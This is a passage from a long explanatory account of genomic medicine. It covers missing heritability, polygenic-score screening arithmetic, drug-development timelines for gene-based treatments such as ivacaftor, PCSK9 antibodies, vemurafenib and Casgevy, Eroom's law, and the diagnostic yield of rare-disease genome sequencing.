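The percentages are not strictly comparable, because the original studies measured heritability in different ways. For height, blood sugar and cholesterol, for instance, the figure is a share of all the variation between people, not just the inherited part. But the differences are large enough to show that macular degeneration was an exception. For type 2 diabetes, where Collins and his co-authors had expected five to ten genes or more, researchers had by then found 18 places in the genome, which together accounted for about one-sixteenth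 of the disease's tendency to run in families.

Geneticists called the gap "missing heritability". Few had expected the first studies to find every variant, and Manolio and colleagues thought the results had considerably surpassed early expectations. They suggested several explanations for the gap. There could be many more common variants with even smaller effects, as well as rare variants with larger effects, which the chips detected poorly. By their calculation, 20 variants that each made up 1 percent of copies and had an odds ratio of 3 would explain most of the clustering of type 2 diabetes in families. The chips also missed many structural variants, where whole stretches of DNA are absent, repeated or reversed. The heritability estimates could also be too high, because relatives share homes and habits as well as genes.

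The last explanation did not work for height. Siblings share half their DNA on average, but the share varies by chance, and in one large study it ranged from 37 to 62 percent. Researchers could therefore check whether siblings who shared more DNA were also closer in height. They again estimated heritability at 80 percent, this time without comparing different kinds of relatives.

### Thousands of very small effects

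In 2010 researchers found much of the missing heritability for height without identifying any specific variants. Unrelated people differ slightly in how much DNA they share, so the researchers measured whether pairs who shared more of the common variants were also more alike in height. Together, the common variants accounted for about 45 percent of the variation in height. According to the NHGRI summary, most of the heritability was in effects too small to pass the significance threshold.

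Researchers then studied more people. The first three genome-wide association studies (GWAS) of height covered more than 50,000 people and found 54 places in the genome that explained about 5 percent of the variation in height, according to the review *Predicting Physical Appearance from DNA Data*. In 2010 researchers raised the count to 180 with data from over 180,000 people. Another review, *Forensic skeletal and molecular anthropology face to face*, reports that these 180 places explained about 10 percent of the variation.

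*A saturated map of common genetic variants associated with human height* (Yengo, Vedantam and colleagues, 2022) combined 281 studies with 5.4 million participants and identified 12,111 variants in 7,209 regions, which cover about 21 percent of the genome. In people of European ancestry, these variants accounted for 40 percent of the variation in height, nearly all that common variants can explain. More participants would now add little, because when the researchers increased the European part of the sample from 2.5 million to 4 million people, they found 2,843 more variants but improved predictions by less than 2.7 percentage points.

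The same variants explained less of the variation in people of non-European ancestry, only about 10 to 20 percent. Three-quarters of the participants were of European ancestry, and a DNA letter that predicts nearby letters well in one population may predict them poorly in another.

Yengo and colleagues also compared predicting height from DNA with predicting it from the parents' heights. The average height of a child's two parents explained about 44 percent of the variation, about as much as DNA did in the largest genetic study of the trait. Combining the two methods explained about 54 percent, because DNA also reflects differences between siblings, who have the same parental average.

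Height is easy to measure and strongly inherited, so it was the most favourable case. *Estimation and mapping of the missing heritability of human phenotypes* (Wainschtein, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) covered 34 traits and diseases, using the complete genome sequences of 347,630 people of European ancestry in the UK Biobank, a large health study. Complete sequences include rare variants that the chips miss. On average, they accounted for 88 percent of the heritability estimated from relatives in the same study, with common variants contributing 68 percentage points and rare ones 20.

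That mostly settles where the heritability was, though less conclusively for diseases. The researchers could not measure the effect of rare variants precisely for most common diseases, and they selected traits for which they could detect an effect, so the 20-point figure may be too high. For type 2 diabetes, sequencing gave a heritability estimate of 40 percent and comparing relatives gave 60 percent, with a wide margin of error.

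Most of the variants responsible for this heritability are also still unidentified. As in the 2010 height study, Wainschtein and colleagues used a method that estimates the combined effect of all variants without identifying individual ones. They also ran an ordinary GWAS on the same traits, with a threshold ten times stricter than usual because they were testing 40 million variants. The associations they found explained on average 31 percent of the heritability from common variants and 11 percent of the heritability from rare variants.

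According to the commentary *The Good News Is That One Side Has Definitively Won*, both sides of the argument over missing heritability accept that the study resolved it, but they disagree about what it showed. One side can point out that most of the heritability measured in families is visible in DNA, and the other that the variants accounted for only 28 percent of the differences between people, averaged over the 34 traits. Another commentary, *The missing heritability question is now (mostly) answered*, reports that two other studies, using different methods and data, also found averages of about 30 percent.

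### Why the location of a variant hides its effect

When researchers find the mutation behind a single-gene disease such as cystic fibrosis, they usually know which protein to study. A GWAS seldom identifies the protein so clearly. Manolio and colleagues reported that more than 80 percent of associated variants lay outside the protein-coding parts of the genome. In the height study, up to 31 percent were more than 50,000 letters away from any gene.

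Part of the explanation is that some of the DNA outside genes controls how much of a protein a cell makes, when, and in which tissues. A variant that ruins a protein often does serious harm, so natural selection tends to keep it rare, while one that slightly changes the amount of a protein can do little enough harm to become common. Wainschtein and colleagues found that variants in coding DNA made up 0.7 percent of the variants studied but contributed about 17 percent of the heritability. The other 83 percent came from the rest of the genome.

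A researcher who finds an association outside a gene first has to work out which letter is responsible. People inherit neighbouring letters together, so dozens may show nearly the same association, and all but one may be harmless. The regions in the height study were about 90,000 letters long on average. The researcher then has to find out which gene that letter influences, which may not be the nearest one. The effect may occur only in one type of cell, or only before birth.

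The densest cluster in the height study was near a gene called ACAN, where Yengo and colleagues found 25 separate associations within 100,000 DNA letters of one another. Researchers had good reason to suspect this gene, because faults in it cause rare growth disorders. Even so, the evidence pointed to several mechanisms at once, including switches outside the gene, changes to the protein it encodes, and a repeated stretch of DNA whose length varies from person to person.

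GWAS are better at revealing the general biology of a trait than at guiding drug development. With data from about 250,000 people, researchers could already identify the main groups of genes involved in height, and larger samples did not change those findings much. But a company developing a drug needs to know which protein to target and whether to make it more or less active, and it can rarely learn either from a GWAS result alone.

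### What a polygenic score can predict

A doctor can use a variant for prediction without understanding it, so weak variants could still be useful in combination. A polygenic score combines the small effects of many variants into one number that estimates a person's inherited risk. For each variant, researchers count how many copies of the risk letter the person has (none, one or two) and multiply by the logarithm of its odds ratio, then add up the results.

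If a score for a disease has an odds ratio of 1.7 per standard deviation, each one-standard-deviation increase in the score multiplies the odds of disease by 1.7. That is a larger effect than almost any single common variant has. The standard deviation measures how widely scores are spread, and about two-thirds of people score within one standard deviation of the average.

We can estimate how well the score predicts disease by assuming that scores follow normal distributions (bell curves) of equal width in people who will stay well and people who will fall ill, with a higher average in the second group. If the averages differ by d standard deviations, each extra standard deviation in a person's score multiplies their odds of disease by e^d. An odds ratio of 1.7 therefore means that d is ln 1.7, or 0.53. The two groups differ on average by only about half a standard deviation, so their curves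 overlap heavily.

A clinic then has to choose a cut-off. If it is willing to raise a false alarm for 5 percent of the people who will stay well, it must set the cut-off at 1.645, since 5 percent of a normal distribution lies above that point. The share of future patients who score above it is:

1 − Φ(1.645 − ln 1.7) = 1 − Φ(1.114) ≈ 0.13

Here Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x. The clinic would catch about 13 percent of future cases. If it tested 1,000 people of whom 50 will fall ill, the results would look like this:

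| | Will fall ill | Will stay well |
|---|---|---|
| Above the cut-off | 7 | 48 |
| Below the cut-off | 43 | 902 |

A person above the cut-off has a risk of about 12 percent, compared with 5 percent for the whole group. That might justify an earlier check-up or a cheap and safe drug. But seven out of eight people above the cut-off would never get the disease, and 43 of the 50 people who would get it would receive a reassuring result.

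The clinic could lower the cut-off to catch more cases, but it would also get more false alarms. Catching 80 percent of future cases with the same 5 percent false-alarm rate would require a much stronger score, with an odds ratio per standard deviation of about 12. The exact numbers depend on assuming two equal bell curves, but a moderate change in their shape would not raise the share of cases caught from 13 percent to 80 percent.

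For this reason, a strong association between a score and a disease is little evidence that the score would be useful for screening. Joyner and Paneth (2019), a physiologist and an epidemiologist critical of genomic medicine, argue that researchers must report how many cases a score catches, how many false alarms it raises, and whether people who take the test end up healthier. Only trials in patients can answer the last question.

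### What the sceptics of 2000 had foreseen

Holtzman and Marteau were right that low penetrance would limit the value of genetic tests for common diseases. Most of the variants that researchers later found were much weaker than the imaginary one used earlier to illustrate their argument, which doubled the risk. Some public-health specialists had replied that they hoped for a combined test. The polygenic score is a test of that kind, and in the example above it misses 87 percent of cases.

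John's table has also held up poorly. Joyner and Paneth wrote that no gene discovered since 1999 multiplies the risk of lung cancer by six, while smoking multiplies it by 20 to 100. They also cited a combined analysis of 18 studies that gave no support to the idea that telling people their genetic risk changes their behaviour. Holtzman and Marteau had suspected that it would not.

Lewontin also seems to have been right to warn that two people with the same disease might have different genetic faults. When thousands of variants contribute to a disease, almost every patient has a different combination of them.

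But some sceptics were too pessimistic about the search itself. In 2002, Terwilliger complained in *A bias-ed assessment of the use of SNPs in human complex traits* that supporters had spoken of imminent successes but had published very few, if any. The successes came within about five years, and researchers have since found thousands of genetic associations that hold up in new samples.

Rare variants did not turn out to be the main explanation either. *Rare and Common Variants* (Gibson, 2012) described a field still divided between people who expected many rare variants with large effects and people who expected common variants with very small ones. The second group was closer to the truth for most of the traits that Wainschtein and colleagues studied. The common-variant hypothesis was half right because common variants do carry most of the heritability, but there are thousands of them instead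 of a few, and almost all have weak effects.

Specialists kept underestimating the number of variants even when they had good data. Shortly before the 2022 height study, researchers predicted from UK Biobank data that 6,000 to 7,000 variants would explain more than 90 percent of the heritability due to common variants. Yengo and colleagues found that about 10,000 explained 80 to 90 percent.

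## Why known genes were slow to become drugs

DNA predicts heart disease and diabetes poorly because the variants involved have weak effects, but patients with single-gene diseases also had to wait for drugs. For cystic fibrosis, 23 years passed between the discovery of the gene and the first drug aimed at the protein it encodes. Finding a gene gives drug developers a place to start, but most of the work and nearly all the failures come later.

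### The steps from a gene to a drug

A developer who starts from a gene first chooses a drug target, usually the protein that the gene encodes, and decides whether a drug should block it or help it work. To find such a drug, chemists test large collections of compounds on the protein or on living cells, then alter the most promising ones until they are strong enough, reach the right tissue and stay in the body long enough. Animal tests then help to set the dose and reveal toxic effects. Next, the company runs three phases of trials in people and submits the results to a regulator, which in the United States is the Food and Drug Administration (FDA).

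Sertkaya and Berger (2024), in *Drug Development*, a report for the US health department, estimated how long each stage takes on average and how many candidates survive it:

| Stage | Main purpose | Average duration | Average patients per trial | Candidates that pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before human trials | Make the compound and test it in cells and animals | 31 months | None | 68% |
| Phase I | Check safety and dose | 28 months | 51 | 60% |
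| Phase II | Look for a benefit in patients | 34 months | 235 | 36% |
| Phase III | Confirm the benefit in a larger group | 38 months | 630 | 66% |
| FDA review | Decide on approval | 16 months | None | 88% |

Multiplying the figures in the last column together gives 8.5 percent, so about one candidate in 12 gets from the laboratory to the market. The durations add up to about 12 years, but companies often start one phase before the previous one has finished.

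*Clinical development times for innovative drugs* (Brown, Wobst and colleagues, 2022) examined 405 drugs that the FDA approved between 2010 and 2020. They took a median of 8.3 years to get from the first human trial to approval, and some took more than 20. Trials have not become faster since. According to *Clinical Trials Day and the Changing Equation of R&D Success* (2026), written for Applied Clinical Trials by an executive at the trials company IQVIA, clinical development took 9.7 years in 2023, 8.9 in 2024 and 10 in 2025. Enrolling patients took 16.3 months in 2025, up from 14.9 the year before. Companies also waited three months longer between trials, according to the IQVIA Institute's *Global R&D Trends 2026* (2026).

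Success rates may be lower than the table suggests, since Sertkaya and Berger took them from older published studies. Their figures imply that about 12 percent of drugs entering phase I reach the market. Norstella's *Why are clinical development success rates falling?*, which uses an industry database for 2014 to 2023, puts the share at 6.7 percent. In both sets of figures, the success rate is lowest in phase II, where developers first find out whether the drug helps patients.

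When a drug fails in trials, it is usually because it doesn't help patients enough. The review *Advancing drug discovery using the power of the human genome* reports that 51 percent of phase II trials between 2005 and 2015 missed their main goal. Lack of efficacy accounted for 88 percent of the projects that the drug company AstraZeneca closed in the later part of phase II. Yet all drugs that enter human trials have already worked in some laboratory model of the disease. Mice with an artificial version of a human illness often poorly predict how patients will respond. AI-assisted drugs have so far followed a similar pattern. *Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal on AI-Enabled Programs* (Roland, 2026) reports higher success in phase I at small companies but no advantage in phase II.

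None of these durations includes the years between finding a gene and having a compound to test. In *From target discovery to clinical drug development with human genetics*, Trajanoska, Bhérer and colleagues (2023) looked for approved non-cancer drugs that began with an inherited genetic finding. They identified 40 such findings, which had led to treatments for 36 rare conditions and four common ones. The median time from discovering the target to approving the drug was 25 years. Since trials and review usually take eight to ten years, more than half of that time passed before anyone took the drug. The true median may be longer, because the study could not count genes that had not yet led to an approved drug.

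At the median of 25 years from discovery to drug, a target discovered in 2001 would lead to a drug in 2026. Collins and his co-authors had expected gene-based drugs for common diseases by 2020.

### Four timelines

The wait varied widely between diseases. For sickle cell disease, the table shows two waits, one starting from the discovery of the fault and the other from the later discovery that made the new treatment possible.

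| Disease and treatment | Key discovery | Human trials began | First approval | Years from discovery to approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cystic fibrosis, ivacaftor | 1989 | 2006 | 2012 | 23 |
| Cystic fibrosis, triple combination | 1989 | 2016 (newest ingredient) | 2019 | 30 |
| High cholesterol, PCSK9 antibodies | 2003 | About 2010 | 2015 | 12 |
| Melanoma, vemurafenib | 2002 | 2006 | 2011 | 9 |
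| Sickle cell disease, gene editing | 1957 (the fault); 2008 (the role of BCL11A) | 2019 | 2023 | 66; 15 |

#### Cystic fibrosis

Researchers put much of their early effort on cystic fibrosis into gene therapy. By 1990 they had corrected the fault in diseased cells in a dish by adding a working copy of the CFTR gene, and in 1993 they began trials in patients. The therapy didn't work well enough in the lungs because the viruses that carried the gene couldn't easily get past the mucus and into enough cells, and any effect soon faded.

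Few companies wanted to look for a conventional drug instead. The disease was rare, and nobody had shown that a pill could repair a faulty CFTR protein. Robert Beall, who ran the Cystic Fibrosis Foundation, a US patient charity, telephoned possible partners, and by the foundation's account only two drug companies returned his calls. According to the Lasker Foundation's history of the discovery, in 1998 he approached Aurora Biosciences, which used robots to test large numbers of compounds. The charity invested $40 million in Aurora in 2000. Vertex Pharmaceuticals bought the company the following year and continued the search.

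The chemists also faced more than one problem, because mutations damage CFTR in different ways. The protein forms a channel through which chloride leaves the cell. Scientific American's *New Cystic Fibrosis Medication a Triumph of Drug Discovery* compares two mutations. With G551D, the channel reaches the cell surface but carries chloride poorly. With F508del, the most common mutation, the protein folds wrongly and does not reach the surface. Ivacaftor improves the flow through channels already at the surface, so on its own it suited only a small minority of patients. For F508del, Vertex needed other molecules to help the protein fold. Two combinations of ivacaftor with one such molecule brought modest gains. Trikafta, which combines it with two, worked much better.

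The regulator accounted for little of the delay. Scudellari reported in *Novel Cystic Fibrosis Drug Approved* that the FDA approved ivacaftor after about three months of review. The triple combination Trikafta was approved 30 years after the gene was discovered, but its newest ingredient, elexacaftor, went from permission for human testing to approval in less than three years (1,043 days). That was one of the two shortest times that Brown and colleagues found. Vertex's earlier cystic fibrosis drugs had each taken more than 2,000 days.

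#### PCSK9 and cholesterol

PCSK9 was a much easier target because natural mutations in the gene had already provided evidence close to that of a drug trial. In 2003 a French team studying families with very high cholesterol found mutations that made the gene's protein too active. The protein causes liver cells to destroy the receptors that remove LDL, the harmful form of cholesterol, from the blood, so the finding suggested that a drug should block it.

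Helen Hobbs and Jonathan Cohen in Dallas then looked for people with mutations that had the opposite effect. They found that about one in 40 Black participants in a large US study had a mutation that disabled one copy of the PCSK9 gene. Those people had LDL levels 28 percent lower than other Black participants and, over 15 years, 88 percent less coronary heart disease. Researchers also found a healthy woman with no working PCSK9. By 2006, before testing a drug in anyone, developers therefore had good evidence that blocking the protein would lower cholesterol, prevent heart disease and do little harm.

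Drug companies spent a few years making antibodies that attach to PCSK9 in the blood, and were testing them in people by about 2010. Trials could show an effect on LDL within weeks, and regulators accepted lower LDL as grounds for approval. The FDA approved two antibodies in July and August 2015. In 2017, a trial of more than 27,000 patients showed that one of them prevented heart attacks. Few targets have this much human evidence, and the review *Mendelian randomization as a tool to inform drug development using human genetics* treats PCSK9 as an outlier.

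#### BRAF and melanoma

The melanoma case comes closest to what the project's leaders had promised. In 2002 researchers at the Sanger Institute, the British sequencing centre, searched tumour DNA systematically for mutations. They found changes in the gene BRAF in about two-thirds of their melanoma samples, though later studies put the share at about half. The changes were nearly always at the same place in the gene, and the altered protein constantly signals the cell to divide.

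BRAF belongs to the kinases, a family of proteins that chemists had recently learned to block. STI-571, the leukaemia drug Collins and McKusick had held up as a model, also blocks one. But sorafenib, the first drug doctors tried, did little for melanoma patients. A small company, Plexxikon, designed a molecule that fitted the mutant protein better and began human trials in 2006. Patients absorbed the first version badly, so the developers had to reformulate it.

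The later trials of the new drug, vemurafenib, could be short because its effect was so clear and because advanced melanoma killed most patients within a year at that time. In the phase III trial, 84 percent of patients on vemurafenib were alive after six months, compared with 64 percent on chemotherapy. The FDA approved it in August 2011, although in half of the patients the tumour was growing again within about six months. A drug to prevent Alzheimer's would need a much longer trial because the disease develops slowly.

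#### Sickle cell disease and gene therapy

Scientists knew the molecular cause of sickle cell disease decades before the genome project. In 1949 Linus Pauling's group showed that patients have abnormal haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in red blood cells. In 1957 Vernon Ingram found that the abnormality was a single wrong amino acid. But red cells are packed with haemoglobin, and no drug could correct the amino acid.

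Doctors knew of a possible way around the sickle cell mutation. Before birth, babies make a different form of haemoglobin, fetal haemoglobin, which the mutation doesn't affect, and adults who keep making it have milder disease. The cancer drug hydroxyurea raises fetal haemoglobin levels in some patients, and the FDA approved it for sickle cell disease in 1998. But nobody understood how the body switches from the fetal form to the adult one.

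Gene therapy, the most direct remedy, suffered a setback just as the genome project reached its peak. Jesse Gelsinger, 18, had a rare liver disorder that impaired his ability to clear ammonia, though diet and medication kept it under control. On 13 September 1999, in a safety trial at the University of Pennsylvania, researchers infused him with a virus carrying a working gene. The virus set off a massive immune reaction, and he died four days later. The FDA found that the researchers had failed to report earlier side effects properly and had enrolled him even though his ammonia was too high. The lead scientist also had a financial interest in a company that supported the work.

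The FDA halted the University of Pennsylvania's gene therapy trials in January 2000, regulators tightened their supervision of the field, and many investors left it. French doctors had used gene therapy to give working immune systems to children born without them, but by early 2003 two of the children had developed leukaemia, because the virus used to deliver the gene had inserted its DNA next to a cancer-causing gene. The FDA suspended similar trials. Caution delayed the field by years, but the dangers were real, and researchers needed much of that time to develop safer ways of delivering genes. The United States did not approve a gene therapy for an inherited disease until 2017.

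Meanwhile, GWAS identified a target that had been missing for treating sickle cell disease. In 2007 and 2008, researchers comparing people with high and low fetal haemoglobin found common variants in a gene called BCL11A. Vijay Sankaran, Stuart Orkin and their colleagues showed in 2008 that its protein switches fetal haemoglobin off. They could not block the protein throughout the body because other cells need it. In 2013 they reported that a stretch of DNA outside the gene's coding sequence boosts BCL11A specifically in developing red cells.

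The year before, scientists had described CRISPR, a gene-editing tool that could cut that stretch. Doctors could now remove a patient's blood stem cells, disable the switch in the laboratory, and return the cells after chemotherapy had cleared space for them. The first sickle cell patient received the treatment in 2019. Britain approved it, under the name Casgevy, in November 2023, and the FDA followed in December. Geneticists had needed a genome-wide search to find the switch, but Casgevy also depended on CRISPR, which came out of research on how bacteria resist viruses. No forecaster in 2000 could have predicted when that tool would arrive.

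### What became of the genomics companies

Genomics companies seemed to have many possible drug targets to pursue in 2001, when the consortium's paper cited a prediction that the number would exceed several thousand. More than 20 years later, the launched drugs in one large industry database acted on only 450 human targets.

Celera could not sustain its business of selling access to its data once the public project was giving away much the same information. The company turned to drug development, and Venter left in January 2002. It later became mainly a diagnostics business, and the laboratory company Quest Diagnostics bought it in 2011 for about $670 million, less than Celera had raised from investors in March 2000 alone. Celera had also made experimental drugs that block the protein BTK. In 2006 it sold them to a small company, Pharmacyclics, which developed one into ibrutinib, a very successful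 drug for leukaemia and lymphoma. Geneticists had identified the BTK gene in 1993, before Celera existed.

Millennium Pharmaceuticals did better for its shareholders. In 1998 the German company Bayer agreed to pay it up to $465 million over five years for 225 drug targets. But the drug that made Millennium valuable, the myeloma treatment bortezomib, came from a company it bought in 1999, not from its own gene discoveries. The Japanese company Takeda bought Millennium for $8.8 billion in 2008.

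Human Genome Sciences arguably came closest to carrying out the original plan. Its scientists searched a large collection of gene fragments for proteins that might serve as drugs or drug targets. In 1999 they described a protein that keeps certain immune cells alive. In 2011 the FDA approved belimumab, an antibody against that protein, making it the first new lupus drug in about 50 years. Several of the company's other drug candidates had failed in trials, and GlaxoSmithKline bought the company in 2012 for about $3 billion.

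The Icelandic company deCODE genetics was very good at finding variants but struggled to make money from them. Using Iceland's detailed family records and DNA from a large part of the population, its scientists published many of the leading studies of common diseases. The company filed for bankruptcy in November 2009, and the drug company Amgen bought it in 2012 for $415 million, largely to help choose and check drug targets. All four companies lost their independence, and those that sold for the most had a drug on the market.

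### Eroom's law

The slow progress of genomics was part of a longer decline in the efficiency of drug research. In *Diagnosing the decline in pharmaceutical R&D efficiency* (2012), Jack Scannell, then an investment analyst, and three colleagues counted the new drugs the FDA approved per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research spending. From 1950 to 2010, the number halved about every nine years. They named the trend Eroom's law by reversing "Moore" in Moore's law, the observation that the number of components on a computer chip doubles about every two years.

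A halving every nine years means a fall of about a hundredfold over 60 years. Research tools improved enormously during part of that time. In a later essay for the OECD, Scannell noted that efficiency gains in DNA sequencing had exceeded even those in computer chips. NHGRI estimates that sequencing a human genome cost about $95 million in 2001 and less than $1,000 by 2022.

In 2012, Scannell and his colleagues proposed four main causes for the decline. They called the first the "better than the Beatles" problem. New drugs for conditions such as high blood pressure and stomach ulcers have to beat good medicines that are now cheap generics, much as a new song would struggle to sell if every Beatles record were free and listeners never tired of them. Regulators have also become more cautious after each scandal and seldom relax the rules. Companies in the good years tended to add staff and spending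 without asking whether either produced more drugs.

The fourth cause bears directly on the genome. They argued that the industry had overestimated what it could gain from molecular biology and from testing huge numbers of compounds. The older approach of trying chemicals in animals or patients and watching what happened tested a drug on a whole living body, though it had looked crude. The newer approach starts with one protein that is thought to cause the disease. If that protein matters less than researchers think, they can efficiently find a perfect molecule for it and still fail in phase II. Scannell and Jim Bosley later modeled this mathematically and found that a small improvement in how well a laboratory test predicts results in patients could help more than testing ten times as many compounds.

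Scannell and his colleagues did not claim to have measured how much each cause contributed, and their ratio of drugs to dollars counts a minor drug the same as a major one. The decline in drugs per dollar also began long before the genome project, so genomics did not cause it. But the figures do show that a huge fall in the price of one research tool had no visible effect on the cost of developing a new drug. The decline stopped around 2010. In 2020, Scannell and other analysts attributed this partly to better information about diseases and a move towards rare diseases and cancers.

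### Genetic evidence and the odds of success

*Refining the impact of genetic evidence on clinical success* (Minikel, Painter and colleagues, 2024) found stronger evidence that genetics helps drug development. The researchers took 29,476 pairings of a drug target with a disease from an industry database of projects added since 2000. They then checked whether human genetics linked the target's gene to the same disease or a very similar one. It did for about 7 percent of the pairings, and these were 2.6 times as likely as the others to get from phase I to market.

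The advantage was largest in phases II and III, where drugs usually fail because they don't work. It was a factor of 3.7 for genes behind single-gene diseases, and above 2 for GWAS findings. The strength of the genetic effect made no clear difference. A common variant may change the amount of a protein only slightly, while a drug can change it a great deal. Statins, the standard cholesterol drugs, block a protein whose gene has only common variants with weak effects. So GWAS results can help in choosing drug targets, even though the tiny effects they find make them poor at predicting disease.

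The study looked back at existing projects, which limits what a company can conclude from it. Most of the genetic support came to light only after the drug project had begun. The review *Translating genome-wide association studies at multiple scales* cites two older classes of diabetes drug whose targets GWAS later confirmed. A successful drug may also prompt geneticists to study its target, which would inflate the ratio. This bias is less of a worry for GWAS, which do not start from a gene chosen in advance, and an earlier study described in *Human genetics as a model for target validation* found a ratio of 1.8 from GWAS evidence alone. King, Davis and Degner (2019), in *Are drug targets with genetic support twice as likely to be approved?*, also tested whether genetic evidence predicted later successes and found that it did for single-gene diseases.

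More importantly, Minikel and colleagues studied only targets that already had a drug in development. Their ratio therefore does not give the chance that a newly discovered gene will lead to a drug, which is far lower. They illustrated this with type 2 diabetes. Four of 19 genes that cause rare inherited forms of diabetes were targets of approved drugs. The 217 genes that GWAS had linked to the disease before 2020 included only one more such target, and the 645 added since then included two.

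The finding is compatible with Eroom's law because that law describes the whole industry's output per dollar, while Minikel and colleagues compared groups of projects within the industry. Only 4.8 percent of the pairings in active trials had inherited genetic support. If those succeed 2.6 times as often as the rest, they raise the industry's overall success rate by only about 8 percent, for example from 10 percent to 10.8. At that base rate, about three-quarters of projects with genetic support would still fail.

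If every project had genetic support, the advantage held for all of them, and costs stayed the same, the industry would get 2.6 times as many drugs for its money. That would be a great improvement, but because the number of drugs per dollar has halved every nine years, it would undo only about 12 years of a 60-year decline.

New genetic evidence also takes years to show up in approvals. Most of the genetic links that Minikel and colleagues counted came from GWAS, largely from the five years before their study. Drug projects that started from a genetic finding took an average of 13 years to reach a first trial and 21 years to win approval. At that pace, drugs based on discoveries made in 2020 would enter trials around 2033 and reach patients around 2041.

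## What genomic medicine had delivered by 2026

Patients can benefit from DNA sequences without waiting 20 years for a new drug. By 2026 doctors were using sequences to diagnose diseases, identify risks, and choose among existing drugs. Many patients with rare diseases and some with cancer had gained a great deal. Healthy people and people with common diseases such as diabetes had gained much less, with one large exception in pregnancy.

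### The price of a genome

NHGRI has estimated since 2001 what the laboratories it funds would spend to sequence one human genome. Wetterstrand and LoTempio, in *The NHGRI Genome Sequencing Cost Curve*, give the whole series. These are some of its points:

| Date | Estimated cost of one human genome |
|---|---|
| September 2001 | $95,263,072 |
| October 2007 | $7,147,571 |
| October 2008 | $342,502 |
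| January 2012 | $7,666 |
| January 2015 | $3,970 |
| November 2019 | $989 |
| May 2022 | $562 |

NHGRI compares the fall in the price of sequencing a genome with Moore's law. At that pace, a genome would still have cost about $74,000 in May 2022. Nearly all of the difference between that figure and the actual price arose from January 2008 onward, when the laboratories switched to machines that read huge numbers of short DNA fragments at once. The price fell about 21-fold in a year, but the decline then slowed, and the price only halved between 2012 and early 2015.

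These figures estimate laboratory costs, and a hospital pays more. NHGRI scales up the cost of reading a million letters to a whole genome, which current machines have to read about 30 times to catch errors (30x coverage). The estimate excludes quality control, most data analysis, and interpretation of the variants. Clinical laboratories must also meet higher standards than research laboratories, and for cancer they sequence both the tumour and healthy tissue, sometimes at more than 90x. *The complete costs of genome sequencing* (Schwarze et al., 2020) added up the cost of every step at a British hospital laboratory and found that a typical rare-disease case, which involves three genomes, cost £7,050.

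NHGRI's series stops in 2022, and the figures for lower prices since then come from companies. Ultima Genomics, a US maker of sequencing machines, started with a $100 genome and cut the price to $80 a year later, one of its executives told The Scientist. On 20 October 2026, Ultima Genomics (2026) announced a $60 genome at 30x coverage, on a machine that can sequence up to 60,000 genomes a year. Its larger rival Illumina objects that Ultima's accuracy figures exclude 4.2 percent of the genome. Both companies have a commercial interest in these claims, but even several times Ultima's price would be well below the $1,000 goal that NHGRI set in 2003.

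### Diagnosing rare diseases

Cheap sequencing has helped most in diagnosing rare diseases, which together affect about 6 percent of people in Western countries. The best-known evidence comes from the pilot of the 100,000 Genomes Project, which the British government launched in 2013. *The 100,000 Genomes Pilot on Rare Disease Diagnosis in Healthcare* (Smedley, Smith and colleagues, 2021) reported on 2,183 patients with 161 kinds of disorder. None had received a genetic diagnosis through usual care in the National Health Service (NHS).

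The researchers sequenced the patients and, where they could, their relatives. A genome contains millions of variants, so software first discarded those that were common, looked harmless or didn't fit the pattern of inheritance. This left a median of 292 candidates for a patient sequenced alone and 29 for a patient sequenced with both parents. The software then looked for variants in genes already linked to the patient's symptoms, and hospital scientists reviewed what was left.

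About a quarter of the patients received a diagnosis, including 35 percent of those whose disorders probably had a single-gene cause and 11 percent of those with more complex causes. The share reached 40 to 55 percent for intellectual disability and for various disorders of sight and hearing. One diagnosis in seven came from extra research outside the automated process, often because the fault lay in DNA that ordinary tests don't cover.

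The pilot had no comparison group, so it can't show how many of these patients a newer, cheaper gene test would have diagnosed. Smedley and colleagues had records of earlier testing for 1,177 patients. Sequencing led to a diagnosis about as often in patients who had been tested before (33 percent) as in those who had not (31 percent), but many of the earlier tests were old.

A diagnosis ended a search that had taken the median patient 75 months and 68 hospital visits, but it seldom changed treatment. Clinicians judged 134 of the 533 diagnoses to be of immediate use. Of those, 59 helped families make decisions about having children, 26 led to extra monitoring, 13 qualified the patient for a clinical trial, and four led to a suggested change of medication.

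The result made a great difference to a few families. A ten-year-old girl in intensive care with chickenpox turned out to have an inherited immune deficiency, which doctors cured with a bone marrow transplant. A boy died at four months without a diagnosis. His DNA later showed that his body could not process vitamin B12 properly, so doctors tested his younger brother within a week of birth and treated him with weekly injections.

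Larger programmes have since had similar results. The French national programme, described in *PFMG2025*, returned 12,737 results for rare diseases and inherited cancer risk by the end of 2023 and found a diagnosis in 30.6 percent. A centre in Stockholm sequenced 15,644 people over ten years and diagnosed 22.6 percent, according to *The genomic medicine center Karolinska 10-year report on genome sequencing*. Much of the variation comes from the choice of patients. *Short-read genome sequencing at population scale* attributes part of the British pilot's higher diagnostic rate, compared with the paper's own cohort of 2,317, to the pilot's many eye patients, who are easier to diagnose. *From Single Cells to Diagnosis* puts the diagnostic rate in routine practice at 20 to 25 percent.

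Many patients also wait a long time. In France the median wait for a rare-disease result was 202 days, although the government had invested €239 million. The NHS made sequencing a routine test for certain rare diseases in 2018 and has since sequenced over 100,000 genomes, according to *Challenges associated with disclosing results from whole genome sequencing*. But BioNews' *Fears raised over NHS Genomics Medicine Service capacity* reported that some families were waiting more than a year. In the first three years of a five-year contract for 300,000 genomes, the NHS had sent off just under 60,000. The service has still helped children tested at Great Ormond Street Hospital, who now learn the genetic cause of their condition at a younger age than before, according to the hospital's *NHS genetic testing gives ‘power’ to families with rare conditions* (2025).

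### Newborns in intensive care

Fast diagnosis matters most for babies who may die or suffer brain damage within days. In the US GEMINI study, 400 seriously ill infants with a suspected genetic disorder each had both a rapid whole-genome sequence and a commercial panel of 1,722 genes at the same time, so differences between patients could not distort the comparison. *Rapid Genome Sequencing Compared to a Gene Panel in Critically Ill Infants* describes the design. Maron and colleagues (2023) reported in JAMA that the genome sequence produced a diagnosis in 49 percent of the infants and the panel in 27 percent. The findings changed the care of 19 percent of the infants.

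In a randomised trial called NICUSeq (2021), researchers sequenced the genomes of 354 acutely ill infants and returned the results after 15 days for one group and after 60 days for the other. By day 60, doctors had changed the treatment of 21 percent of the early group and 10 percent of the late group. The trial did not show that early results improved survival, but it was far too small to settle that question.

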